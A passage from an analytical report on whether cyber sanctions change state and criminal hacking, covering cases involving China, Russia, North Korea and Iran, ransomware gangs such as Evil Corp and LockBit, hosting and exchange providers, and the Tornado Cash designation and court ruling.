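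Australia first used the power on 23 January 2024, against Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian whom it accused of a role in the breach of Medibank, a health insurer. Hackers had stolen the records of about 9.7 million people in October 2022, including some details of medical treatment, and published part of the data on the dark web. The sanctions made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to provide Ermakov with assets, including ransom payments to his cryptocurrency wallet. The United States and Britain sanctioned him at almost the same time. Ermakov was accused of deliberate theft, so nobody had to decide how the three countries' laws apply to accidents.

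## Did sanctions change what states do?

To find out whether sanctions changed a state's conduct, a researcher would need to know how many cyber-attacks the state carried out before and after the sanctions, and how many it would have carried out without them. The state keeps the first two numbers secret, and nobody knows the third.

Spies try not to leave traces, and companies that catch them often keep quiet to protect their reputation and share price. The number of known attacks therefore depends on how hard people look and what companies disclose, as well as on how active the hackers are. Sanctions can also distort this number. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* reports that when the United States sanctioned the Iranian hacker group APT39 in September 2020, officials also published the malware it used. Security companies could then recognise more of the group's intrusions, so APT39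 might have looked more active after the sanctions even if it had slowed down.

Governments also seldom use sanctions alone, so the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of other measures. In December 2016, Obama sanctioned the FSB and the GRU, expelled 35 Russian intelligence officers and barred Russia from two of its compounds, all on the same day.

Governments tend to impose sanctions after unusually bad attacks, and the next attack will probably be milder even if they do nothing. A simple comparison of the year before sanctions with the year after therefore tends to make them look more effective than they are.

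The data are too poor to measure a small effect, but a large one should still be visible. If sanctions usually made states stop hacking, at least some of their main targets should have stopped.

### How often other sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars led by Thomas Biersteker, evaluated UN sanctions against particular people, organisations and sectors. *How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that sanctions succeeded 10 percent of the time when meant to coerce and 27 percent when meant to constrain or to signal.

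Other researchers have found higher success rates. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* cites 34 percent for a large collection of cases that includes trade embargoes, and up to 40 percent for American financial sanctions. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as a sanction and as a success.

None of these figures is about hacking, and there are reasons to expect less from cyber sanctions. UN sanctions bind every country, while only a few governments impose cyber sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also found that sanctions succeeded almost half the time when the target's trade with the sanctioning country exceeded 10 percent of its economy, compared with a third of the time overall. Freezing an intelligence officer's bank account hardly affects his country's trade. Sanctions also work better against democracies and when the demand is narrow, but cyber sanctions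 mostly fall on authoritarian states and often come without a specific demand.

About 40 percent of successful sanctions worked within the first year, while some 60 percent of failed ones lasted more than three years. The usual explanation is that targets adapt, for instance by finding new suppliers. But governments also lift sanctions that have worked and keep those that haven't, so failed sanctions would last longer even if targets didn't adapt.

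### China in 2015

China had far more business with the United States to lose than Russia, North Korea or Iran did. In late August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen American trade secrets. Obama had not yet used the cyber order, and President Xi Jinping was due to make a state visit in September. About ten days after the report, Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, arrived in Washington for talks.

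On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. OFAC did not impose the sanctions.

In June 2016, the security company FireEye published the best-known evidence of what happened next. It had found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in American networks, by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026) reports that a separate academic database of cyber incidents also shows Chinese espionage against the United States falling sharply in 2016.

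But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the threat of sanctions. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and security companies were exposing a series of Chinese hacking groups. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over their hackers. FireEye thought all of these had contributed. It could count only the break-ins it found, so hackers becoming more careful could explain part of the decline.

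The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well outside the agreement, although he believed it had reduced the theft for a time. A month later, prosecutors charged Zhang Shilong and another man over Cloud Hopper, a campaign that had begun by 2014 and continued after the agreement. Yoo and Lee connect the return of Chinese espionage with the export controls that the United States tightened from 2017. The trade war that began in 2018 may matter as much, because China had less reason to keep the agreement once the United States was imposing tariffs anyway.

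The threat of sanctions probably helped produce the agreement. The timing of Meng's trip is hard to explain otherwise, and RUSI's paper on its 2025 meeting also credits the threat of wider economic measures with some influence on the negotiations. It is much less clear how far the agreement reduced hacking, which had already begun to decline. At best, the threat led to two or three years of restraint in one kind of espionage.

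### Russia

The United States began sanctioning the GRU and the FSB on 29 December 2016. Six months later the GRU released NotPetya. OFAC sanctioned the GRU again on 15 March 2018, and the following month the Dutch caught four of its officers outside the OPCW. In October 2019, according to Georgia, Britain and the United States, the GRU disrupted several thousand Georgian websites and took at least two television stations off the air.

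The EU sanctioned the GRU's Unit 74455 in July 2020 and Unit 26165 in October. From March to December that year, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian intelligence had access to the networks of American federal agencies through software from a company called SolarWinds. Unit 74455 tried again to cut off electricity in Ukraine in April 2022. The failed attack on Polish energy plants, which Britain and the EU blamed on the FSB's 16th Centre, took place on 29 December 2025, nine years after the United States first sanctioned the FSB.

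Years of sanctions didn't stop either Russian service or keep them away from power plants. But it's easy to compile a list like this about a country that hacks all the time, and we can't tell from it whether Russia would have done even more without sanctions. The later attacks are also weaker evidence about sanctions than the earlier ones, because the war in Ukraine has given both services a strong reason to continue since 2022.

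Sanctioning intelligence officers who have no money abroad is a poor test of coercion, but the United States has also sanctioned people with a great deal to lose. In April 2018 OFAC sanctioned a group of Russian businessmen close to President Putin, partly for profiting from a state engaged in malicious cyber activity. Forbes estimated that one of them, the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska, lost $3.1 billion. In a lawsuit, he claimed to have lost more than $7.5 billion, or about 81 percent of his wealth.

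*Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, by Vera Rusinova and Ekaterina Martynova, interprets these sanctions using the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Olson argued that a small group with shared interests can organise more easily than a large one, because each member's contribution matters and the others notice if it is missing. A few very rich businessmen might therefore press the government to stop whatever was costing them money. Rusinova and Martynova found no significant fall in Russian hacking after the sanctions, and doubted that the businessmen had much influence over it.

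The sanctions did change Deripaska's conduct. OFAC took his aluminium company, Rusal, off the list in January 2019 after he gave up control of it. He could make that change himself, but he had no authority over the GRU.

The closest thing to a success with Russia came in January 2022, when the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil. The United States had sanctioned people linked to REvil two months earlier. But American officials had also asked Moscow several times to act, and President Biden had raised ransomware with Putin in person. Russia was weeks from invading Ukraine and may have wanted to look cooperative. Arresting criminals is also much easier for a government than restraining its own officers.

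### North Korea

North Korea's hackers steal money as well as secrets, so their activity is easier to measure. The table shows estimates of how much hackers tied to North Korea stole each year, from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It also lists some of the sanctions the United States imposed in response to the country's hacking.

| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen | Some of the American sanctions that year |
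|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million | – |
| 2018 | $522 million | Park Jin Hyok and Chosun Expo (September) |
| 2019 | $271 million | Lazarus and two offshoots (September) |
| 2020 | $300 million | Two alleged money launderers (March) |
| 2021 | $429 million | – |
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Tornado Cash, a service used for laundering (August) |
| 2023 | $661 million | Kimsuky, an espionage group (November) |
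| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Two alleged money launderers (December) |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bankers accused of laundering (November) |

Thefts halved from 2018 to 2019, after Park was sanctioned, but the annual average then rose from about $380 million in 2018–2021 to about $1.4 billion in 2022–2025.

These totals are rough. Chainalysis first put the 2023 figure at $1 billion, then lowered it. Cryptocurrency prices also rose a lot over the period, so the same number of stolen coins was worth more in later years. A single theft can make up most of a year's total, as in 2025, when hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February. Even so, no reasonable correction would make these totals evidence that sanctions succeeded as coercion.

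None of this contradicts the view at RUSI's meeting that North Korea now has more trouble cashing out what it steals. To test that, researchers would need to know what share of the stolen money the hackers turn into cash and how long it takes.

Sanctions may even have encouraged some of the hacking. Yoo and Lee found little North Korean cyber-espionage before 2013, when the UN Security Council tightened its controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Kim Jong Un told his party that March to "break through the blockade". Over the next three years North Korean hackers stole blueprints for the F-15 fighter jet and documents about nuclear power plants, and in 2016 they broke into a South Korean shipbuilder. The timing fits the idea that North Korea stole technology because it couldn't buy it. But Kim was talking about trade and the economy, and North Korea's hackers were becoming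 more skilled in those years anyway.

### Iran

One Iranian company continued its operations after the United States had sanctioned it twice. OFAC designated it in February 2019 under the name Net Peygard Samavat. The company renamed itself Emennet Pasargad, and OFAC designated it again in November 2021, together with six Iranians, for trying to influence the 2020 American election. When the EU listed the company in March 2026, the operations it cited included the sale of *Charlie Hebdo*'s subscriber data in early 2023 and the hacking of billboards at the 2024 Olympics, both of which took place after the second American designation.

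Other Iranian hackers continued too. In the APT39 case of September 2020, the United States sanctioned 45 people and a front company working for Iran's intelligence ministry. In August 2026 it sanctioned more hackers whom it linked to the ministry, over intrusions going back to late 2023. The two countries were at war by then, and an asset freeze is unlikely to stop wartime hacking. The intrusions from 2023 are better evidence that the hacking continued despite the earlier sanctions, because they started well before the war.

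RUSI nevertheless describes Iranian hackers as more directly constrained than Russian ones, particularly when sanctions limit their access to Western technology and international financial services. This is plausible, but Iran has been under broad economic sanctions for decades, and those restrict its banks and technology imports far more than sanctions on five hackers do. The cyber sanctions may therefore add very little to the constraint.

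### Studies of many cases

A researcher can choose cases to support almost any view of sanctions. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, by Rusinova and Martynova, covers at least 20 episodes of sanctions over alleged attacks by states, from the Sony case in January 2015 to the sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022. They concluded that sanctions had not visibly changed the number or intensity of attacks, but thought they worked well as signals.

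They didn't test this statistically, and said there were too few cyber cases to calculate success rates like those for UN sanctions. If cyber sanctions coerced their targets 10 percent of the time, and the cases were independent, there would still be a 12 percent chance of seeing no successes in the study's 20 cases. The study is therefore good evidence against a high success rate but weak evidence against a low one. It also left out threats that governments never carried out, so the 20 cases don't include the Chinese case of 2015, perhaps the best example of successful pressure.

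Both authors worked at the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, and they treat Western accusations against Russia as unproven. But their main finding does not depend on this, and American and European officials have also acknowledged that sanctions rarely stop state hackers.

Researchers have also asked whether sanctions provoke attacks. A study published in 2021 looked for retaliation around sanctions that the United States and the EU threatened or imposed between 2008 and 2016. It used data on denial-of-service attacks, which leave traces in internet traffic even if the victim never reports them. Attacks increased on several of the countries that sanctioned Russia in 2014. The study found no clear pattern across all the cases, but attacks on the United States rose when the target of the sanctions was technologically advanced.

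These sanctions were of every kind, most of them unrelated to hacking, and no one can tell from traffic data alone whether a government or angry volunteers sent the traffic. Still, the result suggests that a country that sanctions a capable opponent may face a few days of unavailable websites, which is tolerable if the sanctions achieve something.

Yoo and Lee studied espionage instead. They compared the number of known state-sponsored espionage incidents with and without export sanctions, across nearly every pair of countries in each year from 2001 to 2020 (711,044 observations in their main model). Countries under export sanctions carried out about 153 percent more incidents against the countries that had sanctioned them, though the estimate is imprecise and its standard error implies a range from roughly 20 to 430 percent. With a different database that runs to 2024 and includes hackers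 outside government, the increase was about 96 percent.

Hostility between countries could explain both the sanctions and the espionage, so Yoo and Lee accounted for strategic rivalry, armed conflict and earlier espionage. They also used a two-stage method that predicts which countries will face sanctions, then uses the part it failed to predict to check whether something unmeasured is driving both sanctions and espionage. They found no sign of this.

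The check is open to doubt because it needs factors that make sanctions more likely but affect espionage only through the sanctions. One factor used was how similarly two countries vote at the UN, but countries that vote against each other probably have other reasons to spy on each other. In the same model, strategic rivals had about 140 times as many incidents as other pairs, so even a small mistake in measuring rivalry could change the result a lot. The Chinese case also fits the argument poorly, because the sanctions database records American export sanctions on China only from 2017, long after China had stolen data on the F-35 fighter jet.

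Yoo and Lee may still be right that countries steal more when they can't buy what they want. Their result is a reason for caution about export controls, such as a ban on selling computer chips to a country. But it provides very little evidence about whether cyber sanctions cause espionage, because freezing an officer's bank account doesn't stop a country from buying what it wants.

### What officials and experts concluded

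RUSI's taskforce discussed cyber sanctions with people who had direct experience of them. The paper came out on 28 October 2025, a month after the meeting (Infosecurity Magazine, *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*). It concluded that sanctions are most useful for making state hackers change tactics, accept delays and take more risks. Gonzalo Saiz, the RUSI researcher behind the paper, said, "Sanctions will not deter all malicious cyber activity" (Computer Weekly, *Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi*).

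RUSI based the paper on public documents and unattributed remarks by officials, former officials, researchers and people from security companies. Some of these people may have seen intelligence that outsiders can't, such as evidence of hackers complaining about a supplier who had dropped them. But readers can't check such claims, and people who designed sanctions have an interest in believing that the sanctions worked. The paper gives no figures for delays, abandoned operations or extra costs.

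Several participants said there was little evidence that the EU's listings had caused significant financial disruption, and the paper recommends that governments report whether anyone has frozen assets or withdrawn services. Participants also thought speed mattered, because a state may no longer connect a sanction with an attack that took place years earlier. The EU took more than two years to list the four GRU officers from the OPCW case, and the GRU probably learned little from a listing that late.

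Former American officials said that the more successful cases began with research into what motivated the hackers and what they feared losing. This approach is sensible and would probably have ruled out many of the travel bans on officers who never travel abroad.

### Attacks that never happened

Supporters of sanctions can reply that nobody sees the attacks that sanctions deter. Russia kept hacking after 2016, but it may have dropped its worst plans. The best evidence for this view is that WannaCry and NotPetya both led to sanctions, and no state has released anything like them since 2017.

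There are other good explanations. NotPetya spread to companies in Russia itself, including the oil company Rosneft, so the GRU had its own reasons not to repeat it. WannaCry earned North Korea almost nothing, and cryptocurrency exchanges were much more profitable. Companies also installed the updates whose absence had let WannaCry spread so quickly. A state afraid of sanctions over destructive attacks would presumably not have attacked the Polish energy plants.

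The claim that sanctions deter attacks in ways no one can see is compatible with any result unless someone says what would count against it. Its defenders can credit sanctions when attacks fall and, when attacks rise, say they would have risen further without sanctions. But deterrence should produce some evidence that researchers could look for.

One sign that a state fears sanctions would be fewer attacks on countries that impose them than on similar countries that don't. A researcher could compare attacks on both groups before and after the EU created its cyber sanctions framework in 2019, though the EU's support for Ukraine would make any comparison involving Russia difficult after 2022.

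The EU sanctioned two GRU units, 74455 and 26165, in 2020, but did not sanction a third, Unit 29155, until December 2024. If sanctions deter, the first two should have become more cautious than the third during those four years. The units do different work, so a difference would be only weak evidence of deterrence, but finding no difference would count against it.

Both tests need better counts of attacks. Traffic measurements help count denial-of-service attacks. EU law now requires many important companies to report serious incidents, which should reduce the number that victims hide. Officials could collect these reports in the same way for years before and after a listing, instead of relying on what security companies happen to publish.

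The most direct evidence would come from inside the hacking organisations. A message in which an officer cancels an operation for fear of sanctions would be stronger evidence than any statistical model. Intelligence agencies may already have such messages, and could declassify them once the sources no longer need protection. Leaks can also help. Internal files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon appeared online in February 2024, before either the United States or the EU had sanctioned it. If files from after the sanctions leaked, researchers could see whether the company's managers had changed which customers or targets they accepted.

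### Whether the threat works better

Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. Targets willing to give in have good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so governments mostly end up sanctioning the stubborn ones. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore makes the method look less effective than it is. Nor does a low success rate after imposition show that governments should have held back, because threats work only if governments sometimes carry them out.

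The American cyber sanctions order began as a threat. War on the Rocks' *Sanctioning to Deter* noted that Obama had created the power to impose sanctions without naming any targets, and saw this as a change in how his administration thought about sanctions. Five months later, that power helped bring Meng to Washington.

The order's general threat of Treasury sanctions against hackers evidently did not deter every country. Russia's GRU still broke into the Democratic Party's computers in the spring of 2016. Obama warned Putin personally that September, but the leaks continued until the election. North Korea later released WannaCry.

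The threat to China was more specific. The administration wanted China to stop stealing trade secrets for its companies, which Xi could agree to without giving up ordinary espionage. The sanctions would have hit companies with customers and banks abroad, and the state visit gave both sides a deadline. By contrast, nobody has told a GRU officer on a sanctions list what he or his government must do to get him removed.

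One favourable case is weak evidence for a policy, and China might have agreed to something before the visit without any threat. But the case suggests that a government trying to coerce another state should threaten sanctions on a company that state values, make one demand it can accept, and say when the sanctions will take effect.

Sanctions are less likely to change a country's behavior if it is already under heavy sanctions. Robert O'Brien, then the American national security adviser, said in October 2020 that the United States had few sanctions left to impose on Russia or Iran, according to *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*. China still has a great deal to lose, but it can also do more damage in return, so governments are reluctant to threaten it.

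## What sanctions did to criminals, service providers and software

A ransomware gang depends on outsiders far more than a military intelligence unit does. It needs victims who can pay, exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash, and companies that rent it servers. Sanctions can deter these outsiders from dealing with the gang even if nobody in it intends to stop hacking.

### How a designation drives partners away

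Suppose a gang locks the files of a company in Ohio and demands $2 million in bitcoin. The company hires a negotiator, its insurer agrees to cover the ransom, and a broker buys the bitcoin. If OFAC has designated the gang, all four risk a fine, even if they didn't know who was behind the attack. OFAC issued a warning about this risk in October 2020 to insurers, banks and companies that help victims recover. The negotiator would risk its whole business for one fee, so it will probably refuse, and the gang may get nothing.

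Officials and researchers at RUSI's 2025 meeting favoured targeting suppliers, and Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* explains why. Unlike most state hackers, a hosting company or exchange often has business in the legitimate economy that it can lose. One participant described the effect of sanctions as "toxifying" a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

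All this depends on the partners recognising whom they are dealing with. A designated gang can change its name, use another gang's software, or send its money through someone who isn't sanctioned. It can also move its business to a country that doesn't enforce the sanctions. The United States often names individuals partly because a group can rebrand more easily than a person can replace his identity and contacts. Evasion is usually a burden, though, and that burden is much of what sanctions achieve when they constrain a target.

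### Evil Corp

Evil Corp is a Russian gang that became known for Dridex, malware that infiltrated hundreds of financial institutions in more than 40 countries, according to CyberScoop. OFAC designated the gang in December 2019, when it was already moving into ransomware. This made the designation more damaging, because ransomware, unlike theft from bank accounts, depends on victims agreeing to pay.

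Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* dates the software changes that followed. Evil Corp had used BitPaymer ransomware since July 2017 and dropped it in early 2020. It introduced WastedLocker that May, then Hades and Phoenix CryptoLocker between December 2020 and about March 2021. *To HADES and Back* (2022), a study by the American security company Mandiant, adds two more names, PayloadBIN and Macaw. WastedLocker attacks stopped after OFAC's warning of October 2020. Some of Evil Corp's partners also pretended to be REvil, a gang not under sanctions at the time.

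In July 2020, WastedLocker ransomware disabled the services of Garmin, which makes sports watches and navigation equipment. Sky News reported that the first company Garmin approached would not negotiate in WastedLocker cases because of the sanctions on Evil Corp, and that Garmin then paid through another company. That second company had publicly questioned whether Evil Corp was behind WastedLocker. If Sky News is right, the sanctions made payment harder to arrange but didn't prevent it.

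By June 2022, Mandiant had high confidence that hackers closely tied to Evil Corp had switched from their own ransomware to LockBit. Many unrelated criminals also rented LockBit, so an investigator who saw only the end of an attack could no longer tell who had carried it out. LockBit's administrator denied the connection and claimed on the gang's website that one of its customers had hacked Mandiant, but the supposed leak contained only the denial. LockBit had a commercial reason to deny the connection, since victims might not pay if they thought some of the money would go to Evil Corp. In October 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, whom British police identified as both a senior member of Evil Corp and a LockBit customer.

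American prosecutors announced charges against Evil Corp members alongside the 2019 sanctions, but the sanctions better explain the changes of name, because a designation makes it illegal to pay the gang a ransom and an indictment alone does not. Mandiant suggested that the hackers may also have used LockBit to avoid the work of developing their own ransomware. They had to give LockBit's operators a share of each ransom, normally 20 percent. The sanctions therefore probably cost Evil Corp money and made it rewrite its software repeatedly. Britain's National Crime Agency also concluded in 2024 that the sanctions and charges had made it harder for the gang to collect ransoms, though its attacks continued.

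### LockBit

LockBit's operators left most attacks to their customers, called affiliates. In February 2024 police from several countries took over the gang's website and seized 34 servers, and officers in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people. LockBit had a new website within a week. On 7 May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Dmitry Khoroshev, the man they identified as its leader, and American prosecutors charged him. Because the leader took a share of the ransoms, anyone who paid LockBit now risked paying a sanctioned person.

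The National Crime Agency announced that day that average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent since the February operation, and that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The decline came before the sanctions on Khoroshev, so it isn't evidence of their effect. OFAC had designated two affiliates in February, but the seizures did the gang much more damage.

The number of victims LockBit claimed then rose. The security company NCC Group counted 176 in May 2024, more than for any other gang. But LockBit had a good reason to appear active that month, and researchers suspected it of recycling old victims. Ransom payments are a better measure, and Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 percent between the first and second halves of 2024.

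Much of that drop probably came from the police operation. The first half of the year includes seven weeks before the seizures, when LockBit was still working normally. Israeli police arrested an alleged LockBit developer in August. Police had also copied the gang's records and shown affiliates that investigators knew their online names, which gave affiliates a reason to leave whether or not victims could legally pay. Ransom payments to all gangs fell by about 35 percent in 2024, so victims were becoming less willing to pay in general.

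Researchers could try to isolate the effect of the sanctions by comparing victims in different countries. If the ban on paying Khoroshev mattered, the share of LockBit victims who paid should have fallen more in the three countries that sanctioned him than elsewhere. The comparison would have to allow for foreign companies that also follow American sanctions, and for victims who hide payments.

LockBit was still operating in 2025. In May an intruder leaked its internal database, which included messages from recent ransom negotiations, and in September the gang released a new version of its ransomware.

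### Zservers, Media Land and 1VPNS

Gangs need servers to store stolen files and control their malware. Ordinary hosting companies cut off customers after enough complaints, so criminals use "bulletproof" hosts, which promise to ignore complaints and police requests.

Zservers, based in the Siberian city of Barnaul, sold this kind of hosting to LockBit affiliates. Canadian police searching an affiliate's home in 2022 found a laptop connected to one of Zservers' IP addresses and running a LockBit control panel. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers on 11 February 2025, and Britain also sanctioned Xhost, a British company that it called a front for Zservers. The same week, Dutch police announced that they had taken 127 of Zservers' servers offline in Amsterdam. The police action explains the immediate loss of those servers, but the sanctions could make it harder for the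 owners to replace them, especially from Western suppliers.

Media Land, the Russian hosting company that the EU listed in July 2026, had been under American, British and Australian sanctions since November 2025. Its owner, Alexander Volosovik, used the online name "Yalishanda". Three years earlier, Mandiant had found that hackers linked to Evil Corp kept some of their control servers with Yalishanda's hosting service. By sanctioning Media Land, governments could therefore put pressure on several gangs at once, including some whose members they hadn't identified. The EU's later listing suggests that ministers thought the company was still worth cutting off, though they may also have wanted to make a public accusation.

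A hosting business can rebrand too. OFAC designated Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July 2025. According to OFAC, Aeza's managers then moved part of its infrastructure to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, to hide the connection. OFAC designated Hypercore in November. Using Hypercore had helped Aeza evade the sanctions for less than five months, but OFAC had to investigate the business again.

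First VPN Service, or 1VPNS, sold virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a customer's internet traffic comes from by sending it through another server. VPNs have many lawful uses, and OFAC did not treat selling them as an offence in itself. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* alleges that the company's main customers were criminals. Since 2014 it had advertised on criminal forums that it kept no user records and would not cooperate with the police. Ransomware gangs used its servers to disguise attacks, deliver malware and manage stolen data.

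European police took down 1VPNS's website and servers in May 2026. OFAC designated the company and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, later that year, so the designation can't have caused the shutdown. It could make rebuilding the service harder, because Rashevskyi has to rent servers from other companies. He had used false names because some of these companies might have refused him over complaints about 1VPNS. The Treasury published two of the names, which will help careful suppliers recognise him, but he can invent another.

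OFAC also designated Yegeniy Silayev, a Belarusian who sold "cryptors", which disguise malware so that security software doesn't recognise it. Seizing servers would do little to stop a business like his. He mainly needs customers and a way to receive their money, and sanctions can put both at risk.

### Garantex and Grinex

Garantex was an exchange where customers could trade cryptocurrency for roubles. It began in Estonia in 2019 but did most of its business in Russia. OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022, after linking more than $100 million of its transactions to criminals and illegal online markets, including nearly $6 million to the Conti ransomware gang.

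Garantex kept operating for almost three years after its designation. Its Russian customers had no duty to obey American sanctions, and many wanted roubles rather than dollars. But it still needed to exchange cryptocurrency with the rest of the world, and American prosecutors later alleged that it changed its main wallet addresses every day so that American exchanges wouldn't recognise them. More than two years after the designation, the exchange OKX announced that it would block accounts that dealt with Garantex, according to The Defiant's *NY Fed Report Shows Mixed Impact of Tornado Cash Sanctions*. Pressure on foreign exchanges was evidently growing, but very slowly.

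In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's websites and servers. Tether, which issues a widely used digital token tied to the dollar, froze about $28 million in the exchange's wallets. Garantex suspended its services, and Indian police arrested one of its alleged administrators a few days later. The EU had also listed Garantex in February, under its Ukraine sanctions. Almost three years of American sanctions had not closed the exchange, so the seizures and the Tether freeze were mostly responsible for its closure.

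The success was brief because Garantex's staff had already prepared a successor called Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan. Garantex customers could recover their balances there through A7A5, a token tied to the rouble. When OFAC designated Grinex in August 2025, it said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Grinex could find enough customers and counterparties among people who weren't much concerned about OFAC sanctions.

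### How Tornado Cash works

Tether could freeze Garantex's tokens because it had kept that power, but the developers of a service that OFAC sanctioned in August 2022 had deliberately given up such control.

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a network that records every payment on a public ledger, the blockchain. The ledger identifies accounts by address, not name, but anyone who links an address to a person can see every payment that person has made or received through it.

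The developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019 as a set of "smart contracts", programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when a user sends them a request. Someone who wants to hide 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, sends it to a pool that accepts only deposits of that size and receives a secret key. Later, he uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The program checks that the key matches an unused deposit without revealing which one. If the pool contains only his deposit, anyone can guess where the money came from, but if a thousand people have made deposits, an observer has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly.

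Users must also pay a network fee to withdraw money. A new address has no ether to pay it with, and sending some from the old address would reveal the link between the two. Many users therefore rely on "relayers", who pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal, along with a charge for themselves. Relayers have to register through a separate program and deposit TORN, Tornado Cash's own token. Holders of TORN can also vote on some features of the service.

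At first, the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public event they called a "trusted setup ceremony". More than 1,100 people took part, according to the appeals court's opinion on the sanctions, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable, so nobody could switch them off or refuse a customer.

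People have good reasons to use such a service. Tyler Almeida, one of the users who later sued, had donated money to Ukraine and didn't want Russian hackers to trace the gift to him. But North Korea used mixers too, and the share of its stolen cryptocurrency that went through them rose from 21 percent in 2019 to more than 65 percent in 2021.

### The designation and its effects

OFAC designated Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, listing its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. That November, it replaced the designation with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. OFAC argued that the founders, developers and token holders formed an organisation, and that the contracts were its property. Americans could still copy and discuss the code, but they needed a licence to withdraw money they had left in a pool.

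The US government accused Tornado Cash of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacker group Lazarus, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. But Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that roughly $7 billion had passed through the service in total, and it tied about $1.5 billion of this to crime.

The pools kept running, but far fewer people used them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the designation, with data from January 2020 to December 2023. The table shows weekly averages.

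| Activity in the pools | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The total value of TORN tokens also fell by 60 percent within days of the sanctions. The main websites for using the pools went offline, and some exchanges began to block money from Tornado Cash. An expert could still send instructions directly to the contracts, but ordinary users no longer had an easy way to use the pools.

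The sanctions may not have caused all the decline. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, two days after the designation, which probably frightened other developers and users. Cryptocurrency prices had also crashed earlier in 2022, and the study's comparison of deposits and withdrawals doesn't adjust for this. But the drop was so large and sudden that the sanctions and the arrest almost certainly caused most of it.

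Users rushed to withdraw money from the pools after the designation, but balances later recovered. On average, every pool except the one for 100-ether deposits held more after the designation than before. This is partly because the "before" period includes early 2020, when the service was new, but by late 2023 some pools were also near or above their old peaks. A patient user with a small amount of money could therefore still hide it. The 100-ether pool held about 4,300 ether less on average, which made a very large theft harder to launder.

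Brownworth and colleagues also studied the companies that process Ethereum transactions. Businesses called builders choose pending transactions and assemble them into blocks, and proposers then select a block to add to the blockchain. If every builder refused Tornado Cash transactions, the pools would be much harder to use, even though the code was intact.

At first, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including them. The builders had apparently been waiting to see whether the law applied to them. Among the large builders, Titan Builder handled nearly all the remaining transactions. But one willing builder was enough to keep the pools usable, and the two largest proposers continued to accept Titan's blocks.

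Companies earned lower fees on average from blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, so Brownworth and colleagues concluded that the companies handled these transactions for philosophical reasons rather than for profit. That may be true of some, but others may have been outside American jurisdiction or not have bothered to check for sanctioned addresses.

North Korea's hackers used the mixer Sinbad until November 2023, when American and European authorities seized its website and OFAC designated it. In March 2024 they returned to another mixer, Tornado Cash, and Elliptic traced more than $12 million from an earlier theft into it. Police could reach Sinbad's operators and servers, but nobody could shut down the Tornado Cash pools that way.

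### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

Almeida and five other users, led by Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury. They lost before the Texas judge, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed on 26 November 2024. The case depended on the meaning of "property". The 1977 law behind most American sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, held that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership normally includes the right to control the thing and keep others from using it. Nobody can control the unchangeable pools or keep others from using them.

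The Treasury replied that its own regulations count "contracts" and "services" as property. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and a user who sends ether to the pools has nobody to make an agreement with. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which can make an offer without a person standing beside it. But a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, and the pools have no such owner. Willett also considered the code a tool for providing a service rather than a service itself, because a service involves human effort.

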